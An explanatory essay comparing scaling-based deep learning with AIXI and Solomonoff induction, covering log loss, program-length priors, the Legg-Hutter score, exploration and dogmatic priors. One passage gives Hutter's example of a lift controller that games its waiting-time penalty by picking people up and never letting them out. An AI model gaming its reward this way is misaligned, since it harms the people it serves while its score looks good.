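# Scaling Deep Learning and Idealised Agent Models as Routes to General Intelligence

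## The two routes to general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks the machine was not prepared for. Researchers have pursued it by two routes. The first is scaling, in which engineers improve a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, mainly by making it larger and giving it more data and computation. This route produced the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In the second, theorists write down a mathematical definition of an optimal general agent, ignoring how long its calculations would take, and then try to turn this idealised agent model into something a computer can run. The best-known such model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000.

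The best-known case for computation is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power have always ended up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence the field's key problem, since without one nobody can rigorously compare approaches or judge progress. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, expects neither present language models nor AIXI to lead to human-level intelligence.

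Sutton and Hutter are closer than the division into two routes suggests, and they disagree mostly about where to begin. Sutton objects to hand-coded knowledge, and AIXI contains no knowledge of any particular domain. Sutton also names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and AIXI combines learning with planning.

### Neural networks and log loss

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence, and they pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. With enough units, the formula can approximate a huge variety of relations between input and output.

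The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network some examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its error is usually measured by log loss. If the network gave probability $p$ to the word that came next, the penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and almost 10 bits for one in a thousand. A confident mistake therefore gets a much larger penalty than an uncertain one, and the average penalty is lowest when the network gives each word the probability with which it really occurs.

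Log loss also measures compression. A network's total log loss over a text is almost exactly the size, in bits, of the file to which a coding program could compress that text using the network's predictions. Hutter made the same connection in the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that researchers rank language systems by perplexity, which they compute from the average log loss, and so in effect rank them by compression.

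### Agents, environments and rewards

A network trained this way only predicts, but AIXI also acts, so its definition must include something for it to act on. An agent is anything that receives inputs and outputs actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. The theory describes the environment as a rule that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action, which completes one cycle. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards over its whole lifetime. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so the agent should give up a queen if doing so makes it more likely to win.

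Hutter and Shane Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student, took the idea of using rewards instead of instructions from tests on animals. Experimenters can't explain to a rat what they want, so they reward it with food. A general test also can't assume that a machine understands instructions. Hutter and Legg admitted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this method doesn't separate the ability to solve a task from the ability to work out what the task is.

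Rewards are also easy to get wrong. In Hutter's example, a lift controller that is penalised for the time people spend waiting at the doors picks everybody up and never lets them out. If the penalty also includes time spent inside the lift, the controller leaves people waiting on the top floor because fetching them would not increase its reward.

In this theory, the environment only has to be computable, meaning that some computer program could work out its responses (or their probabilities) in finite time, however long that takes. The environment may contain dice, opponents or other people, and it does not have to return to an earlier state.

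### Program length as a measure of simplicity

An agent in an unknown environment has to guess the rule behind what it has seen, but infinitely many rules fit any finite record. After a hundred ones in a row, "ones forever" and "a hundred ones, then a hundred zeros" both fit. Almost everyone prefers the first rule because it is simpler, but it is hard to define "simpler" without appealing to taste.

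Universal computers offer a way to measure how simple a rule is. A universal computer, formalised as a universal Turing machine, can run any program and can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Every rule that a computer could follow can therefore be written as a program for this one machine, as a string of zeros and ones whose length can be counted. A program that prints 1 repeatedly is shorter than one that must also keep count and switch to zeros.

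The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Hutter explains $K$ as the size of the smallest possible self-extracting zip file for the data. One odd consequence is that a library of every possible 500-page book has a tiny complexity, because a very short program can print them all, while most of the individual books have an enormous one.

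Lengths depend on the choice of machine, but only up to an additive constant. For any other machine $T$, a fixed translating program lets the reference machine $U$ run whatever $T$ can run, so $K_U(x) \le K_T(x) + c$, where $c$ is the length of the translator and does not depend on the object $x$. This constant hardly matters for long records, but for short ones it can determine which rule comes out as simplest.

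The other problem is that no program can compute $K$ for every object. A computer can run all programs side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed the data so far. But a shorter one may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will finish.

Program length can be converted into probability by giving a rule whose program has $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The result is the universal prior, a starting belief that rules nothing out but favours short programs. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace these two features to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised keeping only the simplest. This does not prove that simple rules are true more often than complicated ones. Hutter suggests either accepting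 the preference for simplicity as a principle that has served science well, or assuming that simple rules govern the world, in which case the preference is provably the best policy in a certain sense.

### A short history

About ten people attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, including Ray Solomonoff, who had trained as a physicist. John McCarthy, an organiser, thought that every mathematical problem might amount to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues did not fit this pattern. McCarthy then wondered whether a machine that had produced the sequence so far would produce a reasonable continuation if it kept running. The participants left the question there, according to Gács and Vitányi (2011) in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

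In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff proposed that a sequence deserves a high probability if it has a very brief description, where a description is a program for a general-purpose computer. He developed four versions of the idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), but conceded that he had few rigorous results. Hardly anyone paid attention until 1968, when the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, began to cite him. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter judged that the theory then stood still for more than twenty years. That is fair for the theory of universal prediction, but its offshoots did develop during that time, as when Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into minimum description length, a practical method for choosing between statistical models.

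Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he never believed the logical theories of AI would work and that he disliked the heuristics of neural networks. He spent four and a half years developing software for a company before he had the idea for AIXI. His April 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined decision theory with Solomonoff's prior. Decision theory can identify the best action if the true probabilities of the environment are known, but they almost never are, so Hutter used Solomonoff's prior in their place. The major drawback, which he named in the abstract, is that no computer can compute the result.

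Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into a single statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. Legg finished his thesis on the subject in 2008 and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

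Neural networks predate these developments, but for long periods they were marginal in the field. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and so suits very large machines. OpenAI trained increasingly large transformers to predict the next word, reached 175 billion weights with GPT-3 in 2020, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

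*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, which compounds to a factor of about a million in ten years. It also lists achievements of recent systems, including translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The claim about the manuscripts comes from OpenAI itself.

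### What "productive" can mean

People who argue about which route has been more productive often mean different things by "productive". They may mean producing working systems, explanations of why systems work, or advice about what to build next. A field can easily produce one of these without the others. For example, steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists developed the thermodynamics to explain them.

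There is little dispute about which route has produced working systems. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent success of AI to scaling, and they grant that the theory behind AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Their assessment is hard to dismiss as partisan because Hutter and Legg, two founders of the theory, are among the co-authors.

The same authors suggest that a network trained on log loss over a vast range of text may be a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. If so, the theory would explain the success of such networks, even though it contributed little to that success. Finding out whether it does takes mathematics and experiments on trained networks, because counting working products can't settle the question.

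Guidance is the hardest to assess, because an idea can influence a designer without leaving a trace in the finished program. Hutter complains that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, gives no help with building the machine. He argues that AIXI does help, because a designer can replace the Kolmogorov complexity in its definition with the best available compressor, and the perfect planning with a search method from computer Go. Scaling offers plainer guidance. A laboratory can use a fitted curve that predicts how much a larger network will improve to decide how large a network to train, even if nobody knows why the curve has its shape.

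Scaling is a method for building networks, but it doesn't define what a perfect one would do. AIXI specifies exactly what the best agent would do and includes no feasible way to build it. Researchers can use both, and Hutter himself guessed that intelligent machines might arrive when top-down and bottom-up work "meet in the middle".

Computer chess used both routes. Under the minimax rule, a player chooses the move that leaves them best off if the opponent always finds the reply that is worst for them, calculating through to the end of the game. This rule defines perfect play, but no computer can carry it out in full. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched a cut-down version of this calculation on special hardware. Sutton counts the match as a win for massive computation, while Hutter treats minimax as the pattern for turning an ideal into a program, and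 both descriptions fit. It is much less certain whether AIXI can do for general intelligence what minimax did for chess. A programmer can stop the minimax calculation after a few moves and still get decent chess, but Genewein and colleagues say that practical algorithms that come from AIXI and also scale remain elusive.

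## How Solomonoff induction predicts

AIXI models the world using Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The symbols are usually bits, which computers already use to store text, pictures and measurements. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other learning problems fit this form too. For example, a researcher can classify a new photograph by adding it to the end of a series of labelled photographs and using the method to predict the next label.

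The method starts with every program that the reference machine can run and gives each the weight it has in the universal prior, $2^{-n}$ for a program of $n$ bits. When data arrive, it discards every program whose output disagrees with them. If a program assigns probabilities instead of making definite predictions, the method multiplies its weight by the probability it assigned to the observed data. The method then takes a weighted average of the predictions of all the remaining programs, rather than choosing a single best one.

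### A worked example

Suppose the data are 010101 and there are only three hypotheses. Hypothesis A, an 8-bit program, alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Hypothesis B, a 13-bit program, alternates for six symbols and then prints only ones. Hypothesis C, a 5-bit program, models a fair coin. These lengths are made up, and the real method would include infinitely many other programs. The starting weights are $2^{-8}$, $2^{-13}$ and $2^{-5}$, a ratio of 32 : 1 : 256.

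| Data so far | A: alternate for ever | B: alternate six times, then ones | C: fair coin | Probability that the next symbol continues the alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 1 | 256 | 0.56 |
| 01 | 32 | 1 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 0101 | 32 | 1 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 010101 | 32 | 1 | 4 | 0.92 |

The fair coin starts with the largest weight because its program is the shortest. But it gives any run of six symbols a probability of only 1/64, so its weight falls from 256 to 4. Hypotheses A and B predicted all six symbols with certainty, so they keep their full weight. For the next symbol, A predicts 0 and contributes 32, the coin contributes half of its 4, and B contributes nothing. The probability of a 0 is therefore $34/37$, or about 0.92.

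If a 0 arrives, B drops out and the probability that the alternation continues rises to 0.97. If a 1 arrives instead, A drops out, leaving B with a weight of 1 and the coin with a weight of 2. Because B was already on the list, a single surprise can reverse the prediction, and the probability of another 1 becomes 2/3.

A and B both fit the six symbols perfectly, so the symbols don't favour either one. The ratio of 32 to 1 between them comes entirely from the five extra bits in B's program.

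### The formula

For the full list of programs, the total weight of those that fit the data $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer produce $x$ if they lose their last bit. Otherwise, the same program would be counted repeatedly with useless bits added to the end.

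The probability that the next symbol is $b$ is the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with $b$:

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

In the example, $M(010101)$ is $37\times2^{-13}$ and $M(0101010)$ is $34\times2^{-13}$, which gives $34/37$ again.

$M(x)$ is also the probability that the machine's output will begin with $x$ if coin tosses determine every bit of its program. Rathmanner and Hutter use this reading to derive the preference for short programs from the assumption that all programs of some great length $L$ are equally likely. If the first 10 bits of a program determine its output, the remaining $L-10$ bits can be anything, so $2^{L-10}$ of the $2^L$ programs behave identically, a share of $2^{-10}$. Shorter programs get more weight because more of the length-$L$ programs begin with them. However, the argument assumes a particular machine, and which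 programs are short depends on that choice.

The formula contains only deterministic programs, so it may seem to leave out the fair coin. But a 5-bit program could tell the machine to copy whatever bits come next on its input. To print 010101, it would need those six bits as well, which makes 11 bits and a weight of $2^{-11}$. The coin hypothesis has the same weight after six symbols, $2^{-5}\times2^{-6}$. This works in general. Up to a constant factor, $M(x)$ equals a weighted average over all computable probability rules,

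$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the rule $\nu$ gives to the data and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that rule.

Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. Solomonoff rescaled the predictions so that they add up to 1. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) explains that theorists accept the missing probability because no mechanical procedure can list only the programs that keep printing, though listing all programs is easy. He is sceptical of attempts to give the missing probability a meaning, such as the probability that the world ends.

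### The main guarantee

Solomonoff published his central theorem in 1978, fourteen years after the theory itself. Suppose that a computable rule $\mu$ generates the data, possibly with some randomness. At each step, compare the probabilities from $M$ with the true ones from $\mu$, square the differences, and add them up. In expectation, the total over an infinite number of steps satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+c,$$

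where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$, $a$ runs over the possible next symbols, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on how long the sequence is. Some authors, including Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, count the error on only one of the two symbols and so get half of $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 693, plus the constant, however long the sequence is. Ignoring the constant, the squared error can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 69,300 steps on average, because 69,300 errors of 0.01 add up to 693.

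The proof rests on a simple property of sums. The true rule $\mu$ is one of the rules in the average $\xi$, and no term in the average is negative. The whole sum is therefore at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

$$\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about log loss:

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu).$$

A predictor's probabilities for successive symbols multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so the total log loss of the average $\xi$ is $-\log_2\xi(x)$. This loss is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than the true rule's, for every sequence of any length. In the worked example, hypothesis A starts with 32/289 of the total weight. If A is true, the total log loss cannot exceed $\log_2(289/32)$, or about 3.2 bits. The first six symbols account for almost 3 of these bits.

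The last part of the proof converts log loss into squared error. The expected extra log loss at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The squared error is never more than $\ln 2$ times this divergence (Li and Teng, 2026, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*), so adding up all the steps gives the bound $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

For a deterministic sequence of bits, the log-loss inequality also limits the number of wrong guesses. The true rule has no log loss in this case. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the method's log loss, because the method gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half. The method can therefore make at most about $K$ wrong guesses over the whole sequence.

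### What the bound leaves open

Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, but they can come at any time. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image whose shortest description takes about a million bits. The bound allows roughly a million errors, and we would expect almost all of them during the first copy.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) proves a refined bound that captures this. It replaces $K(\mu)$ with the length of the shortest program that computes the environment when given the data so far. After one copy of the image, that program only has to repeat the data, so the bound on future errors is tiny. If the future will be very different from the past, the data barely shorten the program, and the bound stays almost as high as before. The theorem therefore holds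 whether or not the future resembles the past, but the bound is much weaker when it doesn't.

The method's predictions also depend, oddly, on how simple the number of past observations is. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability of a zero is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of $n$. A million is easier to describe than 982,093, so the program for "a million ones, then zeros" is short, as it was for hypothesis B, and a zero is more probable after a million ones than after 982,093 of them. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behaviour as sensible caution, because simple numbers are more likely to matter in a world full of structure. The probabilities are in any case very small.

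A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the true rule is computable. If it isn't, part of the guarantee still holds, because the log-loss inequality applies when $\mu$ is any computable predictor, true or not. On any sequence, the average loses at most a fixed number of bits more than that predictor, equal to the length of the predictor's program. If some program can forecast the weather well, Solomonoff induction would eventually do about as well, even if no program could generate the weather. However, no computer can carry out the method in full.

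The proof also works without any preference for simplicity. If the true rule starts with some other positive weight $w$, the same steps limit the extra log loss to $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, since the guarantee requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any other reasonable choice of weights gives about the same bound or a weaker one. Both points are correct. The method eventually learns the truth with any positive weights, but the choice of weights determines which truths it learns quickly.

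### The choice of reference machine

Because program lengths depend on the reference machine, a different machine can reverse a prediction. Suppose hypothesis A takes 13 bits and hypothesis B takes 8 on another universal computer. After the same six symbols, the weights of A, B and C are 1 : 32 : 4, and the probability of a 0 is $3/37$, or about 0.08 instead of 0.92.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which switches from green to blue at a certain date. On a gruesome machine, a run of zeros that changes to ones has a shorter program than one that never changes. Neth argues that, without a principled reason to prefer a more natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros.

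The translating program that limits how far two machines can disagree about complexity also limits how far their predictions can differ, a result known as the invariance theorem. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) gives the existence of such translators as the basic reason for calling the prior universal. If machine $V$ needs a translator of $c$ bits to run the programs of machine $U$, then

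$$M_V(x)\ge2^{-c}M_U(x).$$

A predictor based on $V$ can therefore lose at most $c$ bits more than one based on $U$ over the whole sequence. A translator in the opposite direction gives the corresponding limit for $U$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, for deterministic computable sequences, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) nevertheless call the choice of machine a big open question and say they know of no such theorem for AIXI.

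The constant $c$ can be large. A translator of 1,000 bytes, which is short for software, is 8,000 bits long, so the weights that two machines give to the same hypothesis could differ by a factor of $2^{8000}$. The theorem is no use to a doctor with one yes-or-no result for each of 300 patients, because 300 predictions can't contain 8,000 mistakes anyway. Over a billion bits of text, though, the same constant comes to less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly describes Solomonoff's error bound as the key justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

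Even for long sequences, it matters whether the machines or the data are fixed first. Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are fixed first, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, it is always possible to find two machines that give them complexities as far apart as one likes. On some sequences, the predictions from two machines never converge. When a computable rule generates the data, both sets of predictions converge on the true probabilities, except in cases that have probability zero.

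Rathmanner and Hutter regard the extreme cases as a philosophical nuisance. For any string, however complicated, some machine has a 1-bit program that prints it, but the designer would have to build the string into the machine. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short program can imitate it on an agreed reference machine. This excludes machines with long strings built in, because the imitating program would have to contain the strings too. But nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The test is also too coarse for the worked example, where swapping an 8-bit program with a 13-bit one reversed the prediction. A very short imitating program could undo the swap, so both machines could pass.

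They also propose putting existing knowledge before the new data. If the sequence begins with everything science has recorded, even a small experiment comes at the end of a very long record, and the choice of machine should matter much less. This is a good answer if somebody chose the machine before looking at the record. It doesn't completely remove the problem, because the theorem limits only the total number of extra errors, and some could still occur after the background material.

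Many defenders reply that the differences between machines disappear in the limit, as the data grow. Neth's dilemma, as Sterkenburg reports it, is that they can't combine this reply with their usual answer to the charge that the method is uncomputable, which is to use a computable approximation. Two approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a computable rule generates the data. On this argument, the theorems about the exact method still hold, but they don't automatically protect a working program against a bad choice of machine.

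According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff thought that subjectivity in the choice of universal machine was desirable and necessary. He found a machine that he considered objective, then rejected it because it contained no prior information. On this view, choosing a machine lets the user build in what they already know, and a good choice reduces the data the method needs. Sterkenburg responds that an argument for a particular machine is then an argument for particular assumptions about the world, which every practical learning method needs anyway. Solomonoff's position is easier to defend than the search for a perfectly neutral machine, but it gives up the idea that a single prior is right for everyone.

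## How AIXI chooses actions

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that carries on in the same way whatever the predictor does. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so AIXI needs a prediction for every course of action open to it, and a rule for choosing among them. Hutter gives the simplest version of this rule in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

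The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the cycle. $U$ is the reference machine, $q$ is a program that acts as the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The horizon, $m$, is the agent's last cycle.

### Reading the equation from the inside out

The sum on the far right covers one complete history, which consists of everything that has happened so far and one possible series of future actions, observations and rewards. It adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all the programs that output exactly those observations and rewards when given those actions. Because each program takes the actions as input, a single program can describe the results of many different choices.

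As in Solomonoff induction, AIXI learns by discarding the programs that don't fit the past, and a mixture of deterministic programs also covers environments with random events. The programs' weights don't add up to 1. Dividing them by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn them into probabilities, but it wouldn't change which action is best, because it would divide every action's value by the same number.

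The square brackets contain the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. Past rewards are left out because no action can change them.

The rest of the equation alternates between choosing the best action (max) and averaging over what the environment might return (Σ). It is easiest to follow backwards from the last cycle. For every history that could have occurred by then, the agent finds the action with the highest average reward. It then steps back one cycle and values each action by averaging over its possible results, assuming it will respond to each in the best way. Repeating this back to cycle $k$ gives a value for every action available now. Hutter compares the procedure to minimax, but AIXI averages over the environment's replies where a minimax player assumes the worst one. The number of branches multiplies with every cycle, so the planning alone would be impractical over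 a long life.

A playground slide example in *Universal Intelligence* shows why the agent has to add up several rewards. In cycle $k$, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives $2^{-k}$. An agent that climbs in one cycle slides down in the next. An agent that considers only the next reward would always rest, although over the first two cycles resting twice gives a total of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 1/4.

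### Why exploration needs no separate rule

The slide is a simple problem for an agent that knows how slides work, but an agent that doesn't know its environment must also decide how much reward to give up to learn how it works.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and two cycles left. The left button always gives a reward of 0.6. The right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the programs for these two worlds are both 10 bits long, so they have equal weight. AIXI's full equation would also include infinitely many other programs. One press of the right button gives 0.5 on average, less than the left button's certain 0.6. The table gives the best plan over both cycles.

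| First press | Reward | Probability | Best second press | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 1 | left | 1.2 |
| right | 1 | 1/2 | right | 2 |
| right | 0 | 1/2 | left | 0.6 |

Pressing the right button first is worth $\tfrac12(2+0.6)=1.3$, compared with 1.2 for the left, so AIXI presses the right. It expects to get 0.1 less on the first press than the left button would give, but the result lets it make a better second choice. In the last cycle the information would have no use, so an agent that had not yet tried the right button would press the left.

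This advantage comes from the alternation in the equation. If the agent had to fix both presses in advance, it would expect 1.0 from pressing right twice, 1.1 from pressing each button once, and 1.2 from pressing left twice, so it would press left twice and never explore.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. Some other designs add a novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for seeing surprising things even if they don't help it.

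How much the agent explores depends on its lifetime and its prior. If the program for the bad right button were one bit shorter, that world would have probability 2/3, and pressing right first would be worth only about 1.07. The agent would then press left twice and never learn what the right button does. With three cycles left, the two plans would tie at 1.8, and with four or more, exploring would be better again.

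*Universal Intelligence* makes the same point about lifetimes with a larger example. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes the first after 640 cycles, so which agent is better depends on the lifetime chosen.

### The Legg-Hutter score

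A claim that AIXI is the best possible agent needs a measure of how good an agent is. Legg and Hutter defined the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$, now usually called its Legg-Hutter score, as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

The sum covers all computable environments $\mu$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. To keep the totals finite, Legg and Hutter included only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. The usual alternative is to discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle, but this limits how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95 for each cycle of delay plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the discount rate, some tasks require planning further ahead than it allows.

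Agents specialised for one task score badly. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is only one term in the sum and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter expect a higher score from a far simpler agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well humans would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses.

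AIXI has the highest score because it maximises expected reward over the same weighted mixture of environments that the score uses. Genewein and colleagues note that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every one.

The difference matters in a game that Legg and Hutter describe. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after answering "yes" and loses it after "no". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be answering "yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. AIXI would very probably be shot, because the simplest programs that fit the first twelve rounds don't include the shooting. This doesn't count against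 AIXI's optimality, because games in which "yes" keeps paying have far more weight in the average.

The score is difficult to use as a test. No program can compute it exactly, and Legg (2011) concedes in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. A tester can try an agent in only a finite sample of environments. Genewein and colleagues also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for machines that must be useful in ours. Narrowing the set of worlds would help, but it would require strong assumptions about which world we live in.

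### A prior that prevents exploration

Somebody has to choose a reference machine for AIXI, although Hutter's introduction to the model, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls it a universal theory "without adjustable parameters". This choice is more dangerous for an agent than for a predictor. In the example with two buttons, one extra bit was enough to stop a short-lived agent from exploring. Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can stop AIXI from exploring for as long as its current behaviour earns a modest reward, even if it lives forever.

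Their construction starts with any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "always press the left button", and any ordinary universal mixture of environments, $\xi$. They then define a special environment, $\nu$, that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent obeys the rule. The first time the agent breaks the rule, its reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever, an outcome they call hell. The new mixture is

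$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so $\nu$'s share of its belief stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's value is a weighted average of them, disobeying can be worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI will therefore obey whenever it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from obeying. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. An average reward of 0.02 for obeying is then enough to keep it obedient, even if another button would give a reward of 1 every time. More computation wouldn't help, because AIXI already calculates exactly which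 action is best under its prior.

The same change would barely harm a predictor. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, or roughly 7 in this case, so a predictor's total log loss would rise by at most about that much. The predictor receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct its prior. AIXI, however, receives data only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that its estimate of the reward its own behaviour will earn converges to the truth, but its beliefs about actions it avoids may stay wrong.

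The dogmatic machine could also pass Rathmanner and Hutter's test for a natural machine, which requires that a short program can imitate the machine on an agreed reference machine. The program must include the dogmatic machine's rule of behaviour, but a simple rule takes few bits.

Leike and Hutter give several examples of the damage. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic rule gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the rule and earns 1/3 on average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. The exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which does succeed at predicting sequences because a threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

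Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, which works only for agents with a finite lifetime. Its machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a code that scrambles the agent's $m$ actions. All the codes have equal weight, so AIXI expects the same result on average from every action. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than the designer planned. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

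### What remains of the optimality claims

The Legg-Hutter score also depends on a reference machine. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same machine as the score does. But Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI uses a dogmatic machine and the score uses an ordinary one, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

Someone could also manipulate the score without changing AIXI, by choosing the prior used to weight the environments. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the prior gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and almost any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. By a similar method, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

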